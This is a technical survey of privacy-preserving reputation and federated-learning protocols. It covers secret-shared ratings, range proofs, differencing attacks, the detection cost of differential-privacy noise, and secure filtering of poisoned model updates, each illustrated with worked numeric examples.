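Having more than two peers made little difference. For subjects with at least 50 witnesses, 75.4% of witnesses were protected with k = 1, 85.8% with k = 2 and 86.3% with k = 500. Most of the unprotected witnesses evidently did not strongly trust anyone on the list.

These percentages depend on the bold assumption that Advogato's ratings indicate honesty. Members rated each other as responsible members of the open-source community, and Hasan and colleagues converted the ratings into probabilities of honesty, with 0.99 for a "master" and 0.70 for a "journeyer", the level below. The experiment shows how many members knew somebody they rated highly, but it didn't test whether those people would keep a secret. The exact probabilities also matter, because two journeyers only just meet the limit, with a risk of 0.09. If a journeyer were worth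 0.68 instead, the risk would be slightly over 0.10, and the result for k = 2 would fall back to 75.4%.

### Proving that a rating is in range

The k-shares protocol assumes that witnesses follow the rules, but its secrecy makes cheating easy. In the first example, C could enter 92 instead of 8. Modulo 101, this has the same effect as −9, so the sum would fall from 19 to 2. The assessor would see only that three ratings had a mean of 0.7, and would have no reason to suspect that one of them was impossible.

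*A Decentralized Privacy Preserving Reputation Protocol for the Malicious Adversarial Model* (Hasan, Brunie and colleagues, 2013) prevents this with a protocol called Malicious-k-shares. Each witness encrypts all its shares with its own key and sends them to the assessor. The encryption is homomorphic, so the assessor can multiply the encrypted shares to get an encryption of their sum, but can't read the sum itself. The witness then proves that the sum corresponds to a permitted rating.

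A's shares of 40, 85 and 86 add up to 211, which is 2 × 101 + 9. A discloses the 2 and proves that the encrypted sum is one of the eleven numbers from 202 to 212, without revealing which. The proof contains a challenge and a response for each number. A can fake a response if it picks the challenge itself, and it does this for the ten numbers it didn't encrypt. But the eleven challenges must add up to a hash of values A has already fixed, and A can't control that hash. A therefore can't choose the last challenge, and can answer it only for the number it really encrypted. The assessor checks all eleven responses and can't tell which one is genuine. The proof gets longer with each permitted rating, so it suits a scale from 0 to 10 better than one with thousands of steps.

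A witness could still pass this check and send its peers different shares. To prevent this, it also encrypts each share with the receiving peer's key and proves that both encryptions contain the same number. The peers later prove in a similar way that they added up the shares correctly. All shares pass through the assessor, which can't read them but can see which witness failed to send something. It can then exclude that witness and start again.

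The list of witnesses needs protection too, because a subject could leave out its unhappy clients. In Malicious-k-shares, several other agents keep copies of the list, and the assessor combines the copies. If each of these agents has a 50% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 75% with two agents and 99% with seven. One honest copy is enough to restore missing names, but combining the copies doesn't remove invented ones.

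For 100 witnesses, the protocol needs 402 messages, plus a few to find the agents that keep the lists. With k = 2, those messages include 100 range proofs and 300 proofs that two encryptions match. In their experiments, Hasan and colleagues test whether witnesses can find trustworthy peers and whether scores remain accurate when witnesses who can't find them abstain. They use newer Advogato data and two smaller rating networks from the Squeak and Robots communities. They don't measure how long the proofs take in these experiments.

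| | Advogato | Squeak | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 14,020 | 766 | 16,620 |
| Ratings | 56,652 | 2,928 | 3,593 |
| Witnesses who could protect their rating | about 82% | 91–98% | 49–58% |
| Scores within 0.05 of the full score despite abstentions | over 76% | 100% | 100% |

The last row and the 82% for Advogato cover subjects with at least 25 witnesses, while the ranges for Squeak and Robots include subjects with as few as ten. Hasan and colleagues conclude that a high percentage of agents can find trustworthy peers, which fits the first two networks but not Robots, where over 40% of witnesses could not. The perfect accuracy for Robots also comes from a small sample, since at most 143 members could have 25 of its 3,593 ratings each.

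The accuracy figures are based on the assumption that a witness abstains because it lacks trusted peers, regardless of the rating it would give. In a real market, clients with bad experiences may have more to fear and abstain more often, which would raise scores. The data can't show this effect because Advogato's members gave their ratings openly.

### Sharing with everyone, but faster

In Dimitriou and Michalas's scheme, each witness again shares with all the others. It draws a random number, splits it into n parts and sends one part to each of the other witnesses. It then reports its rating plus its random number, minus all the parts it holds. If A's rating is 9, its random number is 50 and the parts it holds add up to 23, it reports 9 + 50 − 23 = 36. Every part is added once and subtracted once in the overall sum, so the random numbers cancel out and the assessor gets the sum of the ratings,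 19.

The abstract describes this as resistant to n − 1 corrupted participants, but the proofs support that claim only when the assessor is honest. If the assessor is corrupt, at least two witnesses must be honest. With two honest witnesses, the colluders have two equations in three unknowns (the two honest ratings and the difference between the parts those witnesses sent each other), so they learn only the sum of the two ratings. An honest assessor must also keep the score secret, because n − 1 witnesses who see it can subtract their own ratings, as before, to find the remaining one. The protocol protects only against semi-honest participants and has no range check.

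Dimitriou and Michalas's protocol needs about 10,000 messages for 100 witnesses, compared with 602 for k-shares, but this doesn't necessarily make it slower, because all witnesses can send their parts at the same time and report directly to the assessor. In tests with programs connected through a home broadband line, Dimitriou and Michalas found it almost ten times as fast as the previous best protocol, by Dolev and colleagues. The Dolev protocol uses far fewer messages, but each is longer, and the assessor can decrypt the result only by trying possible values.

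### Giving some witnesses more weight

All the sums so far treat witnesses equally, but an assessor may want to rely more on those with a good record. Jøsang and Ismail's discounting does this openly. The private version has to calculate

score = (weight₁ × rating₁ + … + weightₙ × ratingₙ) / (weight₁ + … + weightₙ)

without revealing the ratings to the assessor or, ideally, the weights to the witnesses. If the assessor gives A a weight of 3 and B and C a weight of 1 each, the contractor's score rises from 6.3 to (27 + 2 + 8) / 5 = 7.4.

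Homomorphic encryption can, in principle, weight ratings without revealing the weights to the witnesses. The assessor sends each witness its encrypted weight, which the witness multiplies by its rating without decrypting it. The witnesses combine the results, and the assessor decrypts only the weighted sum. Dimitriou and Michalas report that Dolev and colleagues designed weighted versions of two protocols, one that assumes an honest assessor and one that allows for malicious behaviour by any participant. Malicious-k-shares can't use weights, and its designers leave them to future work.

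But hidden weights create a new danger. An assessor that gives A a weight of 1 and the others 0 receives A's rating as the "sum". With weights of 10,000, 100 and 1, it receives 90,208 and can read off all three ratings. The witnesses can't notice this if they don't know the weights, so a private weighted score also needs a proof that the weights are within reasonable limits. Even then, the assessor could run the calculation twice with slightly different weights and compare the results.

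Hasan and colleagues describe a different approach by Gudes, Gal-Oz and Grubshtein, in which the assessor collects ratings only from witnesses it already trusts. This gives strangers no influence, but it also ignores what they know and hides each rating among fewer others.

### When the sum moves from 19 to 20

As with the Beta score, a change in the sum can expose the newest rating. If a fourth client, D, rates the contractor and the sum rises from 19 to 20, D's rating was 1. Someone who sees only the means can work this out too, since 4 × 5 − 3 × 6.33 ≈ 1. This differencing attack works without accomplices or breaking any encryption. Hasan and colleagues point out that it works against every protocol that can produce the sum both with and without one witness, including their own.

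Without waiting for a new client, a dishonest assessor can complete a calculation with all four witnesses, claim that D failed to respond, and run it again with the other three. It can justify the second run by citing its right to exclude witnesses who disrupt the protocol.

The attack also makes *feedback extortion* possible, in which a contractor threatens a client to get a good rating and then checks from its own score whether the client complied. If the contractor can't check, the client can promise a 10 and give a 1.

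One remedy is to delay the score. Kerschbaum's centralised system, which he described as free of coercion, updates a score only after a certain number of new ratings. If ten ratings arrive together and add up to 78, the contractor can't tell who gave a low one. But as Kerschbaum recognised, the contractor could have accomplices submit nine of the ten, then subtract those from the total to find the tenth. The delay also means that a contractor with one client a week could behave badly for up to ten weeks before its score reflected it.

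Hasan and colleagues propose that new witnesses who trust each other form a group and submit their ratings together. The attacker then learns only the group's sum, as long as the other members are honest. If one member leaves, the rest have to leave as well. Everyone can also see who trusts whom.

They also suggest sampling, in which each witness takes part in a query only with a certain probability. Comparing two sums then reveals D's rating only if D takes part in just one of the queries and the same other witnesses take part in both. With 20 other witnesses who each take part 90% of the time, the probability that the same ones take part both times is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. At 50%, it is about one in a million. The average can still be fairly accurate with half the ratings missing. In the Advogato data, when about 40% of witnesses took part, over 95% of scores for subjects with at least 25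 witnesses were within 0.1 of their true value.

Sampling can make individual ratings easier to work out if the assessor may ask as often as it likes. Under k-shares, witnesses who abstain tell the assessor, so it knows whose ratings are in each sum. Suppose it learns that A and B together gave 11, A and C 17, and B and C 10. Then A's rating is (11 + 17 − 10) / 2 = 9, so B's is 2 and C's is 8. Hasan and colleagues therefore propose limiting how many times each assessor can query each subject, and charging for every query so that assessors who work together are charged too. Another defence is to add random noise to the sum, but then the score is no longer exact.

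### Lies within the permitted range

Without noise or abstentions, hiding the ratings doesn't make the mean any less accurate. The assessor gets 19 from the protocol, just as it would from an open list, but it loses the chance to question the individual ratings.

If C enters 0 instead of its honest rating of 8, the sum falls to 11 and the mean falls from 6.3 to 3.7. The range proof is still valid because 0 is a permitted rating. On this scale, one false rating can shift the mean of n ratings by at most 10/n, which is 0.1 points with 100 witnesses and 2.5 points with four. Entries in Cairn's log have roughly four ratings on average.

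Several liars can do more damage, and an assessor can't detect them from the sum. Suppose 90 clients give a contractor 8 and ten competitors give it 0. An assessor with the full list would notice the ten zeros and could use the median, which is still 8. With only the sum of 720, it calculates a mean of 7.2, the same as if 100 clients had all been slightly less satisfied. Designers of systems that train shared models have a related problem when they try to filter out harmful updates without seeing them.

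The full list of ratings wouldn't prove that the ten were lying, since they could have received bad service or be strict by habit. But an assessor could use it to check whether they rate everyone harshly, ask them for receipts and give less weight to their future reports. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that hiding ratings removes this accountability for both slander and self-promotion ("Privacy prevents accountability of such users") and leave a solution to future work. Similarly, if a client threatens to rate a contractor 0 unless it gives a discount, the contractor can't show that the client carried out the threat, although it also can't check whether giving the discount prevented the 0.

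Some detection is still possible because the protocols don't hide the witnesses' names. An assessor can notice that ten accounts received money from one source, as Xiong and colleagues did with reviewers on public blockchains, but can't see that they all gave the same score. Hasan and colleagues also suggest the usual defence against Sybil attacks, here a trusted authority that issues each user only one key for signing messages. This limits the number of liars but doesn't identify them.

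The assessor could also ask for a separate sum of the ratings from a group it suspects. If the ten competitors' ratings add up to 0 while the other clients' ratings average 8, the group stands out. But this uses the differencing attack as a detection method, and a sum of 0 reveals that everyone in the group gave a 0. Ten honest clients who all gave a 0 after a disastrous job would lose their privacy too.

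## What noisy reports cost in detection

Adding random noise to every published total gives witnesses protection that exact totals cannot, because a rise from 19 to 20 no longer reveals the newest rating. The noise also makes a bad contractor harder to tell from a good one, so an assessor needs more reports to reach a verdict. The number of extra reports depends largely on who adds the noise.

### The guarantee and its two settings

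Differential privacy compares two sets of evidence, D and D′, that differ only in what one witness contributed. A program M that turns evidence into a published result is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, call e^ε the "risk multiplier" because it limits how much one person's data can raise the probability of anything that person fears. Suppose a client believes there is a 2% chance that the contractor will refuse its next job if the client reports a success. With ε = 1, reporting a failure instead can raise that chance to at most 5.4%. The guarantee doesn't cover what people infer from everyone else's reports. If the score shows that the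 contractor fails most of its clients, outsiders will suspect that it failed this one too.

In the *central* setting, witnesses send their true reports to a collector, which adds noise to the total before publishing it. The usual choice is Laplace noise, whose density at x is (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b). Changing one yes-or-no report moves the total, and so the centre of the published total's density curve, by at most 1. The curve's height at any point then changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so b = 1/ε meets the guarantee. With ε = 1, the published total is within 3 of the true total 95% of the time. The collector sees every report, so witnesses must either trust it or replace it with secure aggregation.

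In the *local* setting, witnesses trust nobody, so each report must meet the guarantee on its own. The simplest method is *randomised response*, in which a witness tells the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise reports the opposite. With ε = 1, it tells the truth 73.1% of the time. If someone thought there was a 10% chance that a job had failed, and the witness then reported a failure, they should raise their estimate only to 23%.

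### 39, 50 or 290 reports

Suppose a sound contractor fails 10% of its tasks and a bad one fails 30%. Each witness has seen one task and reports whether it failed, and the assessor wants to limit both false alarms and misses to 5%. Among n reports, the number of failures has a mean of 0.1n and a variance of 0.09n for the sound contractor, and a mean of 0.3n and a variance of 0.21n for the bad one. By the normal approximation, the threshold has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the sound contractor's mean and 1.645 below the bad one's. The gap between the means must be large enough for both:

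0.2n = 1.645 × (√(0.09n + V) + √(0.21n + V))

where V is the variance of any noise in the total.

Plain reports have V = 0, so √n = 1.645 × (0.300 + 0.458) / 0.2 = 6.24 and n is about 39. This estimate is slightly low because the failure count is a whole number. An assessor with 39 reports who rejects contractors with eight or more failures would have exact error rates of 3.7% and 6.6%.

Central Laplace noise with ε = 1 has a variance of 2b² = 2. At n = 50, the left side is 10 and the right side is 1.645 × (2.55 + 3.54), also about 10. The collector's noise therefore raises the number of reports needed by 11.

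With randomised response, a contractor that fails a share p of its tasks gets failure reports at a rate of 0.269 + 0.462p. The assessor can correct for this by subtracting 0.269n from the number of reported failures and dividing by 0.462. The corrected count is right on average, but each witness's coin toss adds e^ε / (e^ε − 1)² = 0.92 to its variance. V is now 0.92n, so √n = 1.645 × (√1.01 + √1.13) / 0.2 = 17.0, and n is about 290.

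The local setting costs so much more because every witness brings its own noise. The collector adds noise once, and its effect fades as reports accumulate. With 290 witnesses, the noise has a variance of 2 in the central setting and 267 in the local one. The gap widens as ε gets smaller:

| ε | Risk multiplier e^ε | Reports needed, central | Reports needed, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 42 | 89 |
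| 1 | 2.7 | 50 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 254 | about 27,000 |

These figures apply when each witness files one report. If a witness may file ten and wants to hide all of them, its data can change the total by 10, so the collector has to add ten times as much noise. Detection at ε = 1 then requires 254 reports, as in the bottom row.

The figures also assume honest witnesses, and local noise gives dishonest ones more influence. A witness that skips the coin toss and always reports a failure adds (1 − 0.269) / 0.462 = 1.58 failures to the corrected count, compared with 1 in an open count. At ε = 0.1 it adds 10.5. The assessor can't detect the lie from this one report, because the noise makes honest witnesses report some failures that didn't happen.

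Many witnesses would trust some people but not everyone. *Differential privacy on trust graphs*, thenote.app's summary of research on such cases, describes a scheme in which every user either belongs to a chosen group or trusts someone in it. Group members collect their neighbours' true data and add noise to the subtotals. In the example, ten such collectors with ε = 1 would bring the noise variance to 20 and the number of reports to about 96.

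### Publishing the score again

A score is useful only if it reflects the contractor's current conduct, but each new release uses the old reports again. Kearns and colleagues set out the basic rule that privacy losses add up. Intuitively, someone who compares many releases can average out the fresh noise. If a service publishes a noisy running total every week with ε = 1, a report from the first week has a total ε of 52 after a year, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

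To keep the year's loss at 1, the service could give each release an ε of 1/52. The noise would then be 52 times as large, and the assessor would need about 1,230 reports instead of 50. A more refined composition rule, which Kearns and colleagues also give, lets the loss grow with roughly the square root of the number of releases in exchange for a small δ. With δ at one in a million, the form they state helps with daily releases but not with 52 weekly ones.

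A better schedule publishes noisy subtotals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks. The running total through week 47, for example, is the sum of blocks of 32, 8, 4, 2 and 1 weeks. Any running total in the year needs at most five blocks. Each report falls into at most six blocks, so each block can have an ε of 1/6. The assessor then needs about 330 reports.

However, running totals are a poor way to catch an agent that turns bad, because its earlier good reports hide the new failures. The service could instead publish separate batches of new reports, so that each report enters only one release and its privacy loss stays at 1. If the contractor gets five reports a week, collecting 39 plain reports takes about eight weeks, 50 reports with central noise takes ten, and 290 randomised reports takes 58. If the contractor turns bad halfway through a batch, the good reports already in that batch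 may hide the change until the next batch is complete.

An assessor with open reports can do better by checking after every one. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026) uses a rule called CUSUM (cumulative sum), set for the same failure rates as in the example. Each failure adds ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10 to a running tally, each success subtracts 0.25, and the tally never falls below zero. Three failures in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, which sounds when the tally reaches 3. A contractor that has turned bad adds an average of 0.154 per report and would trigger the alarm after roughly 20 reports, or four weeks.

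The assessor can also run CUSUM on locally randomised reports, since processing a report that is already noisy loses no further privacy. But a reported failure is now much weaker evidence and adds only 0.26 to the sum, so the alarm takes 12 reported failures in a row or, on average, roughly 160 reports. A witness must repeat its original answer whenever someone asks again, because if it randomised its answer afresh for each of 25 requests, the majority of its answers would be true with a probability above 99%. In the central setting, checking after every report would require a new noisy release each time, which would lose more privacy.

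### Protecting witnesses but not the subject

So far the noise has hidden what one witness reported. Hiding the contractor's own conduct in the same way would require the verdict to be nearly the same no matter what all the witnesses reported.

*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) shows why such a verdict would be of little use. If two sets of evidence call for different yes-or-no answers but the privacy guarantee must make them hard to distinguish, the program will give the wrong answer for at least one of them with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^ε). A lower error rate for both would mean that the program returned "bad" for the bad contractor more than e^ε times as often as for the sound one, which would violate the guarantee. The minimum error is 26.9% with ε = 1 and 47.5% with ε = 0.1, and more reports do not reduce it. Error rates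 of 5% for both would require e^ε to be at least 19.

Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the population into a protected group and a targeted group. Their examples of targets are terrorists among citizens and infected people during an epidemic. An agency holds a network of contacts and can learn a person's group only through a costly investigation, so it has to choose whom to investigate. Their version of differential privacy limits how much the published list of targets can reveal about the contacts of any protected person. It doesn't hide who belongs to which group or which targets deal with each other.

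Their algorithm starts with a known target and investigates its contacts, then the contacts of each new target, until it has found the whole cluster. This stage needs no noise because the targets it finds depend only on links between targets. To find another cluster, the algorithm ranks everyone else by closeness to the known targets, for example by the number of shared contacts, and adds Laplace noise to the rankings. The total privacy loss is ε times the number of additional clusters, regardless of how many people the agency investigates. An assessor could use the same method to find a ring of fake reviewers without revealing honest reviewers' dealings.

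In tests on a network of 235,710 film actors with simulated targets, the risk multiplier stayed below 2. The private search performed about as well as the ordinary one when most targets were in one large cluster, but worse when they were in several smaller ones. When the targets were widely scattered, neither search found many.

The guarantee covers only what outsiders learn from the list. The agency still sees the whole network and investigates many innocent people. Kearns and colleagues point out that investigating everybody would satisfy their definition perfectly, since the list would then not depend on the network. They also assume that each person's group is fixed and that an investigation reveals it with certainty, but for a contractor this is what is in dispute.

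### When being unusual is the evidence

Fraud detection often looks for records that differ from the rest, and whether a record stands out depends on other people's data. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls finding outliers and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting", and proposes releasing statistics such as the number of outliers instead of naming them. A marketplace can use these statistics to notice that something is wrong, but an assessor can't use them to tell which contractor to avoid.

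Asif and colleagues want to identify which records are outliers. They call a record an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, lie within a distance r of it. Ordinary differential privacy makes a database containing an anomalous record hard to distinguish from the same database without it. But the correct answers for the two databases differ, because removing the record also removes the anomaly. The minimum error of 1 / (1 + e^ε) therefore applies to almost every real anomaly.

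Their alternative, *sensitive privacy*, gives the full guarantee only to records that are normal or would become normal if up to k records were added or removed. Their program works out the correct label and then flips it with probability

e^(−ε(λ − 1)) / (1 + e^ε)

where λ is at most the number of protected records that would have to change to alter the label. Removing the anomaly itself no longer counts as such a change, so λ can be large for an isolated record. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 101, the program would be wrong only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

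Asif and colleagues compared this method with the best possible differentially private program for the same task, at ε = 0.1, on 284,807 credit-card transactions and 3,772 thyroid records. The differentially private program identified 52.5% of the anomalies (its recall) in each dataset. This method identified 99.7% of those in the credit-card data and 89.9% of those in the thyroid data, but only 31% of the thyroid records it labelled as anomalies were anomalies. The method works less well on small datasets because fewer records have to change to alter a label.

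These percentages measure agreement with the definition of an anomaly, not how many of the transactions were fraudulent. An honest contractor that takes on an unusual kind of work would also stand out and lose some of its protection. In the research that *PCOR* (2021) reviews, Lui and Pass instead set each person's protection according to how unusual their data are, to protect outliers. Their choice makes sense if outliers are mostly vulnerable people, and Asif and colleagues' does if they are mostly wrongdoers, but the data alone don't show which is the case.

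### Noise and liars in shared learning

Agents can also pool evidence by training a shared model. Each agent, or "worker", calculates how the model should change to fit its own records and sends this update to a server, which combines the updates. A malicious worker can send a false update. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) examines how accurate such a model can be if it must withstand false updates and keep honest workers' records private from the server.

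They assume n workers with m records each, of whom up to f, fewer than half, are malicious. The server follows the protocol but is curious, so everything that an honest worker sends must be differentially private with respect to each of its records. If each worker has one record, this is the local setting. The error is the amount by which the model's loss on honest workers' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. For a squared loss, it must be at least of the order of

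d / (ε²nm²) + f / (ε²nm²) + f × G² / n

where d is the number of parameters in the model and G measures how much honest workers' data differ from each other. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

Without liars, only the error from privacy remains, d / (ε²nm²). Without privacy, the error from tolerating liars is f × G² / n, because the server can't tell a false update from an honest update computed from unusual data. A further error of f / (ε²nm²) arises only when the system has to both protect privacy and tolerate liars.

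Allouah and colleagues prove this additional error by using an algorithm that tolerates liars to estimate the average of one worker's data. Since any f workers could be lying, the algorithm has to work well for every group of n − f workers. The researchers give the algorithm one real dataset, f invented ones filled with −1, and n − f − 1 invented ones filled with +1. They can then estimate the real dataset's average from its output, with an error of at most about (n − f) / (f + 1) times the algorithm's usual error. Privacy requires the error of that estimate to be at least about 1 / (ε²m²), so the usual error can't be less than (f + 1) / (n − f) times this amount.

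For a model with a million parameters and ten liars, the additional error is negligible compared with the error due to privacy. But a reputation score is a single number, so d = 1, and with ten liars the additional error is ten times the error due to privacy. Doubling m, the number of records per worker, divides both errors by four.

The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. With 100 workers, each needs at least six records, and if each has 100, ε can't exceed 0.008. Allouah and colleagues say a different proof would remove such limits but give a slightly weaker bound. For workers with only one record, they cite earlier research with comparable bounds, which assumes the server queries each worker only once.

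Their algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound. It repeats the following steps:

1. The server sends the current model to all workers.
2. Each worker calculates an update from a random sample of its records, limits how much any record can contribute, and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.
3. It averages this with its earlier updates, which reduces the noise, and sends the result.
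4. The server looks for the n − f updates that agree most closely, meaning that their variance in the direction where they differ most is as small as possible, and averages them.

Checking every possible group in step 4 soon becomes impractical, since 100 workers with ten liars give about 17 trillion groups. The match between algorithm and bound also holds only for smooth, strongly convex losses, whose graph is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural network losses don't have this shape. Allouah and colleagues prove that SAFE-DSHB also makes progress on other smooth losses, but not that it is the best possible method for them.

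The conflict between privacy and robustness depends on workers hiding their data from the server. Allouah and colleagues cite research showing that the two can help each other when the server is trusted. Central privacy requires limiting the influence of any one record, which also limits what a liar can do with that record.

### Cancelling noise and weaker assumptions

Two later papers reduce the conflict. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) avoid much of the error that local noise adds by having each pair of workers share a secret random seed. Both workers generate the same noise from the seed, then one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The server can't read the individual updates, but the shared noise cancels out in the sum, much like the random numbers in Dimitriou and Michalas's protocol. Each worker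 also adds a small amount of independent noise, which stays in the sum and protects it.

Shared noise makes malicious workers harder to find because it also hides how much each update differs from the others. If the server discards one worker, the noise it shared with the others no longer cancels out. The CAFCOR method therefore uses a new filter that finds the direction in which the updates vary most and repeatedly reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction, which avoids checking every group. Malicious workers may give their seeds to the server, which removes part of the honest workers' protection.

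CAFCOR comes close to the accuracy of central privacy when few workers are malicious, and falls back to the local setting if no workers share a seed. Allouah and colleagues tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard sets of small images. The server must still follow the protocol, and every pair of workers must exchange a seed once beforehand, or 4,950 exchanges for 100 workers.

In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) stay in the local setting but drop the assumption that any one record can change the model only by a limited amount, which fails even for simple squared losses. Their guarantee covers non-convex losses and holds with high probability, not just on average, though their experiments use only small networks and MNIST. They also point out that the published error rate of DP-BREM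 contradicts the lower bound, and trace this to an unrealistic assumption about the workers' averaged updates. Neither paper shows that untrusting workers can do better than the bound under its original conditions. CAFCOR gets better results by assuming shared secrets.

### Two ratings per trader

In the example, an assessor needs 39 reports even without noise, and real rating networks often have far fewer per trader. Butt studied Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace whose 5,881 traders had given each other 35,592 ratings, 90% of them positive. The median trader had received two. Butt replaced 20% of the traders with simulated attackers. The "strategic" attackers among them behaved honestly 70% of the time and received positive ratings 69.9% of the time. An assessor trying to tell these attackers from honest traders faces almost the same problem as in the example, but has only two reports on the median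 trader instead of 39.

Butt calculated the highest F1 that any detector could reach using only the number of positive and negative ratings each trader had received. For strategic attackers and two ratings per trader, this ceiling was 0.451, which corresponds to flagging every trader with at least one negative rating. Among 1,000 traders, this would catch about 102 of the 200 attackers and falsely accuse 152 of the 800 honest traders. Butt says the ceiling comes from flagging traders who are more likely than not to be attackers, but that rule would flag only traders with two negative ratings, and its F1 would be about 0.16.

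More ratings raise the ceiling considerably. The table shows Butt's averages for eight types of attack, together with the F1 that the CUSUM-based detector achieved:

| Ratings received | Median in group | Ceiling | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.573 | 0.545 |
| 3–5 | 4 | 0.640 | 0.576 |
| 6–10 | 7 | 0.723 | 0.589 |
| More than 10 | 19 | 0.883 | 0.672 |

The detector slightly exceeded the ceiling for traders with one rating, so the ceilings are best read as estimates. The simulated attackers also kept to a fixed strategy, and attackers that adapted to their scores would be harder to catch. Depending on the attack, only 19–59% of attackers received enough ratings that the CUSUM alarm could go off.

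Noise removes most of the little evidence that two ratings provide. With randomised response at ε = 1, the best possible F1 against strategic attackers falls from 0.45 to about 0.34. Flagging every trader without looking at any ratings would give 0.33. Central noise does no better here because its advantage comes from adding noise once for many reports, and there are only two.

Butt's ceiling doesn't apply to detectors that also use the pattern of who rated whom. Skorupka and colleagues, whom Butt cites, trained classifiers on labelled examples of such patterns and reported much higher accuracy. Butt treats their work as addressing a different problem, because fraud detection has to cope with traders whose behaviour changes over time. A system that adds noise to each rating could still use these patterns, unless it also hides the network.

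## Finding a dishonest contributor in hidden data

A secret sum stays exact, but it hides the individual contributions that the server would compare to find a dishonest contributor. This is a problem for industrial sites that want to train an intrusion detector together, a model that recognises attacks in network traffic. In this kind of training, called *federated learning*, a server averages the sites' updates to the model's parameters. Each site is both a witness and a subject, because its update is evidence about attacks and the server must decide whether to rely on it.

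Sites have reason to hide their updates, which can reveal what attacks they have suffered. But a compromised site can submit a poisoned update that makes the shared detector miss attacks. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) try to reject such updates without seeing them.

### How a sum hides a poisoned update

Secure aggregation often relies on *pairwise masks*, which cancel out in the sum like the shared noise in CAFCOR but hide each update completely.

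Suppose a model has two parameters. Sites A and B submit honest updates, and C submits a poisoned one. The masks are (17, 60) for A and B, (45, 8) for A and C, and (30, 71) for B and C. All sums are modulo 101.

| Site | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | + (17, 60) + (45, 8) | (66, 69) |
| B | (3, 2) | − (17, 60) + (30, 71) | (16, 13) |
| C | (−5, 3) | − (45, 8) − (30, 71) | (21, 25) |
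| Sum | (2, 6) | 0 | (2, 6) |

Without C, the sum would have been (7, 3). The server can't detect the problem from the actual sum, (2, 6), because three honest sites with updates of (1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 2) would produce the same result. The individual updates would show that A and B are only 1.4 apart, while C is more than 8 away from both. A range check like the one for ratings wouldn't help much here, because the harm comes from the direction of C's update, and its numbers are not unusually large.

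A protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues combines pairwise masks with secret sharing, so that the server still gets a sum if some participants drop out (summarised in Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*). *CQSA* (2026) points out that such protocols can prevent the server from seeing malicious behaviour. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) acknowledges that a single malicious participant can manipulate an average, but its encrypted averaging protocol assumes that all participants follow the rules.

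The usual defences compare individual updates. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, define three of them:

- *Krum* adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious ones it should tolerate. It keeps the update with the lowest total. A variant called multi-Krum keeps several.
- *Trimmed mean* takes each parameter separately, discards the f highest and f lowest values, and averages the rest.
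- *FLTrust* trains the model on a small clean dataset to get a reference update. It gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction, and none to those that point away from it. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.

### Testing an update in two halves

PVBRF-ID adapts the idea behind FLTrust to updates that no server can read. It needs two servers that don't collude, run for example by an oil company's security centre and by a contractor. They share a small set of clean, labelled traffic, called the root set. Each round has six steps:

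1. The servers train the current model on the root set and publish the direction of the resulting reference update. They also publish a maximum length for the sites' updates, which is 3.5 times the length of the reference.
2. Each site splits its update into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one to each server with a commitment to each share.
3. The servers jointly test whether the update is within the maximum length and whether its cosine with the reference is at least −0.3. The negative threshold leaves room for honest sites with unusual traffic.
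4. The test reveals one *accept bit* per site, which is 1 if the update passed and 0 if it failed.
5. Each server adds up its shares of the accepted updates and publishes the total. The two totals add up to the sum of the accepted updates, which the servers use to improve the model.
6. Anyone can check the published totals against the commitments.

To test the direction, each server multiplies its share by the public reference, and the two results add up to the product that the cosine requires. The length is harder because it involves squaring hidden numbers. A trusted dealer therefore gives the servers shares of a random vector a and of its squared length. The servers reveal only the difference e between the update u and a, which looks random, and use the identity

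|u|² = |e|² + 2(e · a) + |a|².

For C's update of (−5, 3) and a = (20, 7), e is (−25, −4) and the squared length is 641 − 1,056 + 449 = 34. Each server has only a share of the last two terms, so neither can compute the 34. A secure comparison then checks the hidden results against the limits.

With a reference of (4, 2), the maximum length is 15.7, so C's update passes the length test at 5.8. It fails the direction test because its cosine with the reference is −0.54, while A and B pass with cosines of 0.98 and 0.99. The servers therefore release the sum of A's and B's updates, (7, 3). A could subtract its own update from this sum to find B's, so a site's privacy also depends on how many other sites pass. The published algorithm does not set a minimum number.

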